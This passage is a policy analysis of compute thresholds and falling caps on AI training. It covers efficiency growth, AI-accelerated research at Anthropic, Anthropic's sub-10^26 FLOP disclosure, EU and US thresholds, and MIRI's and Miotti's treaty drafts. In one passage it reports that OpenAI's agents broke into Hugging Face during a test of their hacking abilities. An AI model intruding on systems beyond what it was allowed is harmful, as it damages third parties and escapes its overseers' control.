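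Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates compare the pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's doubling compares the total pace with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, fairly close to Anthropic's private estimate.

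The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is good, but the evidence for a factor of exactly two is weak. The evidence also doesn't show that other companies have sped up equally. However, a drafter who relied on rates from 2012 to 2025 would be assuming that the acceleration is an error or will soon reverse. METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

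### What a doubled rate does to a cap

A cap lasts ln(M) / ln(a) years, so if algorithmic efficiency improves twice as fast, the annual factor a is squared and the cap lasts half as long. A tenfold margin lasts 25 months at a factor of 3 but less than 13 months at a factor of 9.

But METR's estimate concerns capability, which grows through both compute and efficiency. If capability grows twice as fast while compute grows no faster than before, the contribution from efficiency has to more than double. The Rosetta Stone paper's figures give a rough idea of how much. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 came from better algorithms and data and 0.25 from more compute. At twice the pace, it would rise by 1.1 units a year, and compute would still supply 0.25, so efficiency would have to supply 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. With the paper's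 k of 0.168, the annual efficiency factor would be exp(0.85 / 0.168), or about 160 instead of 6.

| Pace of capability growth compared with before | Implied annual efficiency factor | Months until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 15 |
| 1.3 times | 16 | 10 |
| 1.4 times | 22 | 9 |
| 2 times | 160 | 5 |
| 3 times | 4,200 | 3 |

These figures are rough. They apply one company's acceleration to the whole frontier, depend on an uncertain value of k, and count as efficiency any gain from using more inference compute per task. Even so, the smallest acceleration that METR considers likely would shorten the cap's life by a third. The delay that the cap causes shrinks even more. On the earlier assumptions about compute growth, it falls from almost seven months at an annual factor of 6 to little more than one month at 160.

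AI could still assist research under a cap, because companies could keep running the models they already had. METR's best guess is that assistance from such models already accounts for most of the speed-up. A cap would slow the improvement of these assistants, because developers could no longer improve them through larger training runs. If the cap were set well below the frontier, the best assistants would for some time be the models trained before it took effect, and research might stay at its accelerated pace without speeding up further. Once developers could train better models than these within the limit, each gain in efficiency would again produce better assistants, which could help find the next gain.

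### When the rate keeps rising

METR sees a significant risk that further progress will accelerate research even more. That would be a particular problem for a cap that falls on a schedule written in advance. Suppose the drafters start with a tenfold margin and lower the cap sixfold each year to match an annual efficiency factor of 6. The margin stays at 10 as long as the factor stays at 6. If the rate of progress doubles after one year, the factor becomes 36 and the margin shrinks sixfold a year, so the cap stops binding about 15 months after the doubling.

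If the rate doubled every year, which is far more than METR has observed, the annual factor would be 6 in the first year, 36 in the second and about 1,300 in the third. The cap would fail about five weeks into the third year. A cap that fell 36-fold a year from the start would last only about a year longer, and in the first year it would fall six times faster than necessary, which would forbid many harmless models. It would drop from 10^26 FLOP to about 2 × 10^21 by the end of the third year.

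A cap could also tighten too fast. If research became harder and the annual efficiency gain fell to twofold, a cap that fell sixfold a year would become stricter than safety required, by a further factor of three each year. No fixed schedule suits both cases, and the evidence can't yet rule out either.

A regulator could correct the schedule, but only after noticing that the rate had changed. METR's estimate came a year after the acceleration began and took eleven weeks of access to confidential data. Anthropic's public statements hadn't made the change clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. The measurements are also becoming less reliable. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic lowered its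 confidence that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

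## What has happened to the thresholds already in law

President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. The models released in the three years since can be used to test the claim that a fixed number of FLOP covers less capability each year. The test is complicated because spending on training has also grown, which puts more models over a fixed threshold even as better methods let a model of the same ability stay below it.

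### Where the numbers stood when lawmakers chose them

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold was a fifth of that amount, so its rule covered the strongest existing models from the start. The threshold in the American executive order was twice Gemini Ultra's compute, so the order applied only to models larger than any then known to have been trained.

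By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. California adopted the 10^26 threshold a few months later. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The states legislated about two years after the executive order, but their threshold still covered almost no models on the market.

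### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would pass each number by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Largest model of 2023, relative to it | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median and 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 times as large | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | Half as large | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

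Kumar and Manning first projected how much computation the world will use for AI. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate analysis of chip supply and spending by the leading developers projected growth of 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight as the first, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and research experiments.

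Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Developers use nearly all of it on the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra took about 90%. Across the range they consider plausible, models ten times as large receive between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. They also had to assume what share of a year's training compute goes to the largest single run, and varied it from 5% to 50%.

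In the middle of that range, where models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute, each tenfold class of sizes contains about the same number of models. The method then reduces approximately to a short formula. If B is the largest run of the year, s is its share of the compute used to train released models, and X is the threshold, then

new models above X in a year ≈ ln(B / X) / s

If the largest run is ten times the threshold and takes 15% of the compute, about 15 models pass the threshold that year. If the largest run then grows fourfold and its share stays the same, about 25 models pass it the next year. This is why Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the year before. A low share for the largest run raises the count sharply, because many developers can then train models with nearly as much compute.

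They also considered a threshold defined relative to the largest run so far, such as a tenth of it. The largest run is then always 10 times the threshold, so the number of new models above the threshold each year stays roughly constant. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, which a regulator with a fixed number of staff could handle. But a relative threshold rises as spending rises, so it makes the efficiency problem worse. If somebody trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a rival model that reached the same capability with a twentieth of the compute would fall below it.

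The forecasts count models rather than legal duties. Neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and the EU may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. But companies that modify someone else's model may also owe duties, and the forecasts leave them out. Epoch's database misses some smaller models because it includes only notable ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

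The forecast is hard to check against events because developers rarely publish their training compute. To reach the medians, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP has to grow about 5.5-fold from its April 2025 count, and the number above 10^26 about fortyfold. The first increase seems likely, since 30 models had already passed 10^25 and a run of that size keeps getting cheaper. The second depends on the largest developers spending their growing budgets on ever larger single runs, and since 2025 some have not done so.

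### Stronger models with less compute

DeepSeek-V3 was an early example of a strong model that fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of that amount. The EU therefore doesn't automatically presume that the model poses systemic risk, though the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model and was released about six months later. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning for a smaller base model instead of training a larger one. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

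Figures that became public in late 2026 fit this account. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at 0.876 against 0.902. Yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 149 against 137. These figures don't measure compute, so Epoch's comparison is still an estimate.

Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, because OpenAI was acquiring many more chips and would eventually use them for a larger model. According to Zvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. Larger runs or better methods could explain this, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

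### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave much more direct evidence about its own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who documented the scaling curves in 2020. Kaplan (2026) was mainly replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. But Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports.

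Sam McCandlish made the same statement on X, specifying that it covered "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*. The user who started the discussion, backslashN (2026), adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training, so the low total doesn't come from leaving out reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability. Total training compute is therefore a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He also thinks that, as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because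 experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

If the largest training runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year from the size of Gemini Ultra, they would have reached 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Most of Anthropic's models that year used less than a thirtieth of that. The expectation that only developers behind the leaders would drop below a fixed reporting threshold assumed that the leaders would keep enlarging their runs. Anthropic's models below the threshold include some of the strongest in the world.

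According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish argued that compute tracks the pace of the frontier less closely than people expect, and that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is doing more of the research into algorithms. He concluded that rules should consider what models can do and how much AI accelerates research, as well as the size of single runs.

He also argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models if regulators used it alone, and that reliance on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. IT之家 reported no compute figure for the models involved, so outsiders can't check this example, though his general argument doesn't depend on it.

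The practical effect in California is smaller than the disclosure might suggest. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is still covered if any of its larger models passed that number, but it must publish transparency reports only for new models above it. Anthropic publishes detailed documentation for its smaller models anyway. A less open company that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never exceeded 10^26 FLOP would weaken the law more, because it would have no obligations under it.

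### What the figure leaves open

Anthropic reported the figure itself and gave no totals for individual models. METR's staff saw the company's compute records in the autumn, and Anthropic has promised to admit permanent outside evaluators, so an independent check is possible. The company may benefit from a reputation for efficient training, particularly since it was preparing to list its shares, as ETV Bharat reported in November. But McCandlish used the figure to argue for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and he acknowledged that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively. This makes the company less likely to have understated its compute.

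The statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that it could be true even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's larger model families, used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. If he is right, the exceptions are mostly the strongest models.

Nesov had guessed that training the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000, and now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic. An experienced outsider can thus place a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Any count of models above 10^26 FLOP that relies on outside estimates, including one used to check Kumar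 and Manning's forecast, could contain the same error.

Anthropic also hasn't said whether its figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU counts that compute, so some models below 10^26 by the company's count might have a higher total under the EU's rules. All of them could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Finally, the statement covers only released models. Anthropic also disclosed three internal models, the newest of which scored 186.3 in November on the company's version of the capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute the internal models took. It has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心, and Nesov expects that model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, the leading models may soon be well above the American threshold again,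 and the period below it could prove to be a pause between generations of hardware. Kaplan thinks the opposite is possible.

### The responses

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter drew the same conclusion, that covert projects are easier than Plan A's creators assumed and a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

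Nesov was less alarmed, because he thinks what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and the largest Claude models may still need more than 10^26 FLOP. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as proof that a threshold of that size is useless, but it depends on his guesses about models whose compute Anthropic hasn't published.

The general argument had support before the disclosure. In November, Tenobrus, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, called pretraining loss "directionally much better than just compute" as a basis for pacing AI development, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain a large part of the recent acceleration. Zvi agreed that the measure was useful but noted that it covers only pretraining. Whether loss could serve as a legal limit is a separate dispute. Both comments assume, as Anthropic argues, that counting FLOP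 alone now misses much of what makes models stronger.

### Anthropic's case for 10^25

McCandlish said Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25 instead. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, although it can't see their figures.

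The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the longer proposal that includes this recommendation. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic is therefore proposing a lower compute threshold than SB 53's and stricter requirements than any in that law.

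If Kumar and Manning's median estimate is right, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone would cover about 165 models by the end of 2028, including many from small companies. The revenue and spending tests would exempt most of those companies, but they would also exempt a small, efficient developer whose model was as capable as a large company's.

A tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets only part of the efficiency gains since 2023. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 takes about 4 × 10^24 three years later. With a sixfold annual gain, it takes about 5 × 10^23. Both figures are below 10^25, so the new threshold would still miss models that the executive order would have covered if they had been trained with 2023 methods. That may be acceptable, since a capability that seemed alarming in 2023 could be ordinary by now. But it means that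 Anthropic's number reflects a judgement about which developers deserve attention today, rather than an attempt to keep covering the same capabilities.

A lower threshold would still count every FLOP equally, whatever kind of training it was used for. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warned that rules based on training compute might quickly become outdated and that a regulator might struggle to revise them. They recommended regulating large developers as companies instead. Anthropic's proposal goes partway in that direction. It also includes a yearly review and an eventual change to thresholds based on capability.

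In 2025 Epoch AI still defended compute as a way to choose which models to scrutinize, because frontier capabilities would probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't refute that, since the company's strongest models may well be its largest. But a threshold also has to cover other strong models, and one set at 10^26 FLOP no longer does so reliably.

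### Reading this record as evidence about caps

None of these laws prohibits training a model, so no developer has yet had to keep its best model under a compute limit. Anthropic's models used less than 10^26 FLOP because the company found this an efficient way to build them. If a worldwide cap of 10^26 FLOP had applied since 2023, most of the 2026 Claude models would still have been legal to train, assuming Anthropic could have found the same methods.

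That assumption may not hold. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos, whose training may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cap that applied to everyone would have prevented Anthropic from training a teacher of that size, and the smaller Opus 4.8 might have been weaker without it. But a cap on single runs would have left the company's remaining chips free for the experiments that Kaplan considers essential. We can't tell from the disclosure which effect would have been larger.

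Nesov's estimates roughly illustrate how a cap's safety margin shrinks. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A model as good as Fable 5.0 would then need about 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for such a model would have fallen from three times the cap to about the cap itself in roughly a year or less, which fits an annual efficiency factor of 3 or more. A model as good as Fable 5.2 would still need more than the cap allows. These figures rest on one person's guesses about secret numbers, so their agreement with the earlier estimates adds little support.

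Developers would also behave differently under a cap. A reporting threshold gives them little reason to use less compute, since publishing a safety report is a much smaller burden than giving up a stronger model. Under a cap, more efficient methods would be valuable because they would be the only legal way to train a more capable model. The three years of reporting thresholds may therefore understate how quickly developers would improve their methods under a cap. Those years also provide no evidence about cheating, because training runs of any size were legal and nobody needed to hide one.

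The disclosure gives very little information about much lower caps. "Considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, and even the second figure is five times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Whether a frontier model could be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP depends on progress at a scale for which Anthropic has published no figures.

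## Setting a cap that falls over time

Lawmakers could offset better training methods by lowering the cap every year. If the compute needed for each capability falls threefold a year and the cap falls threefold too, the strongest model developers may lawfully train stays about as capable as before. Barnett argues that the threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allows. Choosing the rate is the hard part, because estimates of the annual efficiency gain range from less than twofold to about 60-fold.

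### The rate a cap has to match

Suppose drafters set a cap at C FLOP and divide it by d each year. A run at the limit uses C / d^t FLOP after t years, and better methods multiply its effect by a^t, so

effective compute at the cap = C × (a / d)^t

If d equals a, this stays at C. If d is smaller, the safety margin M shrinks by a factor of a / d each year, and the cap stops binding after

t = ln(M) / ln(a / d)

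With d = 1, this is the formula for a fixed cap.

Holding effective compute constant holds capability constant only if the rate *a* measures the right kind of progress. A cap far below the strongest existing models has to fall at the catch-up rate, perhaps 20-fold a year, while a cap at the frontier has to fall only at the frontier rate, perhaps sixfold a year. Neither rate includes gains that need no training, such as better prompting or new tools for a finished model. The argument also assumes that a given capability stays equally dangerous.

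Finally, inspectors have to be able to enforce each lower cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that governments would have to monitor more and more compute as efficiency improves, or monitor a large amount from the start.

### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose a cap starts at 10^26 FLOP when training a model with the dangerous capability takes 10^27, a tenfold margin. The drafters rely on the estimate of algorithmic progress for 2012 to 2023 and lower the cap threefold a year, but efficiency actually improves 16-fold a year. The margin then shrinks by a factor of about 5.3 a year and runs out after about 16 months, when the cap has fallen to roughly 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A fixed cap would have lasted ten months, so the schedule adds only about half a year.

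If the regulator discovered the error after one year, the margin would already have shrunk from 10 to 1.9. To restore it, the regulator would have to cut the cap immediately from 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to 6.3 × 10^24. Any company that had bought chips for a run between those two sizes would have to cancel that run.

Years until a tenfold margin runs out:

| Yearly cut in the cap | True factor 3 | True factor 6 | True factor 16 | True factor 60 |
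|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | Never | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | Never, but 2 times too strict after a year | Never | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 16-fold | Never, but 5.3 times too strict after a year | Never, but 2.7 times too strict after a year | Never | 1.7 |

If the cap falls too fast, a regulator will soon hear complaints from companies whose harmless models it forbids. A cap that falls too slowly is much harder to notice, because everyone complies and nothing seems wrong until a lawful training run produces a dangerous model. Someone who thinks that model could do irreversible harm has good reason to err towards the faster rate. But the error compounds, so a cap that falls 16-fold a year when it should fall 3-fold is 28 times too strict after two years.

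### Schedules and formulas

The simplest design is a schedule in the text of the law or treaty. The negotiators decide once, using the estimates they have at the time, and the cap then falls without further votes or data from companies. But they can't correct the schedule without reopening the agreement.

A formula would replace the negotiators' guess with a measurement. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a compute limit. They suggest adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance, measured by a broad set of capability tests, with less compute than the previous best. They consider such tests good enough for adjusting the limit, but not for triggering a pause, because nobody can test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

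They don't give an equation, but a simple one would multiply the starting cap by the least compute that now matches a reference model, then divide by the compute that model originally took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already uses this kind of data in its direct comparison of models. The paper also estimates how much more capable models become on the same compute budget, with a median gain of around 0.4 units a year. At the paper's central value of k, that equals an efficiency factor of about 11, close to the median of 10 from the direct comparison.

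Under such a formula, Scher's forecast for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would lower a cap of 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 in one year. The forecast measures catch-up progress, though, and if frontier developers gain only sixfold a year, the cap would by then be more than three times too strict for them. A formula could use a slower rate derived from frontier models, but it would then depend again on the uncertain value of k.

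The formula also lowers the cap only after somebody has trained an efficient model, tested it and disclosed its compute. A company that reported a breakthrough would lower its own limit along with everybody else's, so it would have a reason to keep quiet or, as Heim and Koessler warn, to underperform deliberately on the tests. They add that researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to use or at what point in a model's life to apply it. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice of tests open and want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

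Heim and Koessler describe another kind of automatic rule, which ties a threshold to the largest training run so far or sets it at a tenth of that run. This could suit a reporting threshold, but it can't work for a cap, because the cap would stop the largest run from growing and so the threshold would never change.

### Review by a regulator or treaty body

Al Ramiah and colleagues call a regular meeting of experts the "low-tech" method of revising a limit, and most actual designs rely on something like it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest. Under its draft, states would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21. Developers of regulated systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.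 A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of compute, so the treaty doesn't depend entirely on the thresholds.

The member states would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least yearly after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. According to the draft, dangerous AI will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and new prompting techniques, and its summary says both thresholds are expected to come down. The draft sets no rate of reduction, evidence requirement or voting rule for the yearly meeting. An international agency, which the states would still have to negotiate, would later adjust the numbers. It could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. *Taking control*, the companion policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, includes the same yearly discussion but would have the United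 States and the United Kingdom begin with national caps.

MIRI's draft treaty allows much faster changes. Its technical body monitors developments continuously, and the body's director-general can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto, so a lasting cut needs the consent of both governments.

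Drafters could reverse that default by combining a review with a schedule, which neither treaty does. The cap would fall every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, so the limit would tighten during a deadlock instead of weakening. This design would protect against delay, but a government that thought the schedule too harsh could escape it only by persuading its rival or leaving the treaty.

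The technical body would also have better data than any regulator has today. Before each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would give the body all their training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the compute. The body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Scher and colleagues expect these runs to keep the body "(somewhat)" informed about any algorithmic progress that continues despite the treaty. Its information would be incomplete because monitored runs may use only approved methods. A new method would first appear in a run below 10^22 FLOP or in a secret one, and nobody would report either.

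Estimates therefore arrive after the gains, no matter who does the estimating. The relevant delay is the age of the evidence when the regulator acts plus the time until it acts again. If the cap stays constant between those actions, the margin shrinks by a factor of *a* for every year of delay.

| Total delay | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 6 | Factor of 16 | Factor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
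| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| 18 months | 5 | 15 | 64 | 465 |

A treaty conference that meets once a year and relies on evidence six months old would have the delay in the last row. A tenfold margin would be enough for that delay if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, but not by a factor of 6. Heim and Koessler recommended that the US government review its threshold at least every couple of months, although President Biden's order required updates only on a "regular basis". Even frequent reviews can't catch every gain in time because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, developers can use a better algorithm in their next pretraining run.

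### The European power to amend

The European Commission already has the kind of power these proposals describe. It can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, which doesn't need the approval of the full Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this power as a model for acting quickly.

The European Commission has so far been slow to update the AI Act's compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contained the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the Commission had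 not used its power to change it by then.

That was 31 months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. In that time, methods become about 17 times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, and about 100 times as efficient if it grows sixfold each year. In either case, a delay that long would have used up a tenfold margin under a cap.

A reporting threshold creates less urgency than a cap, and the pressure in Brussels seems to be toward raising the threshold rather than lowering it. Bertuzzi is concerned that tens of models would soon pass a number chosen for the technology of 2023. The Commission also has to balance keeping the rules up to date against companies' need to know which rules will apply. Negotiators of a falling cap would face the same tension, because companies plan large training runs long before they start them.

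### Starting low instead

A very low starting cap makes delays in lowering it less dangerous. Negotiators choose it once, based on existing models, and accept that it will forbid many harmless models. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP mainly follows this approach. Its researchers think today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but they don't know how much more compute a dangerous one would need, so they set the cap well below the frontier. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars.

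MIRI also considered a different aim, which is to stop anyone from ever training a model better than those that exist when the treaty begins. Someone worried about job losses might want this, since even small improvements could matter. MIRI's own goal is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, so it hopes current models are below the dangerous level and treats the gap as a safety margin.

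The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have appeared harmless so far. Under the definition of FLOP, inspectors would count either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by using fewer, higher-precision operations.

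MIRI intends its limit of 10^24 FLOP to leave room for better methods, but part of that room may disappear before the treaty starts. Its researchers assumed that an agreement would take effect one to two years after they wrote. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, that wait would shrink the margin by a factor of 3 to 9. At 16 a year, it would shrink by a factor of 16 to 256. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and the version in conference proceedings of July 2026 repeats this assessment. In those eight months, the effective compute available at 10^24 FLOP would have doubled at the slower rate and grown about sixfold at the faster one, so the assessment may still have been correct, but with a smaller margin.

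### Reasons to raise the number

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold may have to go up as well as down. Regulators set a precautionary threshold because they don't know which models are risky. As they learn more, they may find that many models above the threshold are harmless, and then they should raise it. Better methods and cheaper chips also bring more startups and academics under the rules, which takes time and money for them and the regulator. Raising the threshold reduces this burden, though Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the regulator would be accepting more risk.

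The argument from cost applies mainly to reporting thresholds. Developers below a cap owe no paperwork for approaching it, and the fact that more of them can afford to train at the limit is little reason to let them exceed it. The argument from knowledge does apply to a cap, and it is strong. If models near the limit proved harmless, the cap could fall more slowly than efficiency improves, or even rise.

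But a cap bars everyone from training the models that would supply this knowledge, apart from any exempted for safety evaluations. MIRI suggests that if algorithms and data stopped changing, regulators might be able to use small runs to predict the results of larger ones. Halting algorithmic progress might therefore make it safer to raise the cap later. Regulators would not have that prospect if methods kept improving and the cap kept falling in response.

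### Ordinary research and older models

A falling cap eventually reaches people who have no interest in building dangerous AI. If MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP fell threefold a year, to match the slower estimates of algorithmic progress, it would reach 10^22 after a little over four years. At 16-fold a year, it would get there in 20 months. A typical notable model in 2023 used about 10^22 FLOP to train, and a run of that size costs around $10,000 at MIRI's prices. The ban would then cover training runs that a university department could pay for from a small grant.

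Supporters of a cap can answer with exceptions. MIRI's draft treaty lets the technical body exempt work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, either by allowing supervised runs above the cap or by presuming approval for runs in the monitored band. This helps developers of specialised systems more than researchers who study general language models, which are what the treaty restricts. As the cap falls, the body has to judge more exemptions, which gives it more chances to misjudge a project or favour a well-connected applicant.

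Existing models pose a different difficulty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many had released the weights, the parameters needed to run a model, so no government could recall them. MIRI's treaty lets people keep using such models, but it treats any later training of them as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's much stricter draft forbids developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, which would in principle make these models illegal. Enforcing that ban against copies already on private computers would be very hard.

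Existing models weaken a falling cap because developers can use them to train new ones, which is why a low cap has to fall at the catch-up rate. Existing models can also improve within the limits, because researchers may find better ways to post-train them with 10^23 FLOP or to use them without further training. The post-training limit would therefore have to fall too, at its own rate, and there is even less evidence about what that rate should be. MIRI can reasonably reply that it doesn't consider these models dangerous yet, and that a limit on modifying them is better than none. That reply becomes weaker with each stronger model that developers release before a treaty begins.

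### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap needs to be paired with a ban on research that makes training more efficient. They think a halt may have to continue for decades, and a fixed cap can last that long only if efficiency almost stops improving. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of less than about 1.26 a year. For a tenfold margin, the factor would have to stay below 1.12. A falling cap can't replace the ban over that period. If efficiency tripled every year, 20 years of matching cuts would bring a cap of 10^24 FLOP down to about 3 × 10^14, which a single H100 performs in less than a second.

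Scher and colleagues think a cap alone would fail, for three reasons. First, steady progress shrinks the size of cluster that inspectors must watch, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress, and a jump like that might come with little warning. Third, researchers might develop a different approach to AI that needs far less compute from the start, and no FLOP limit based on present models would help then.

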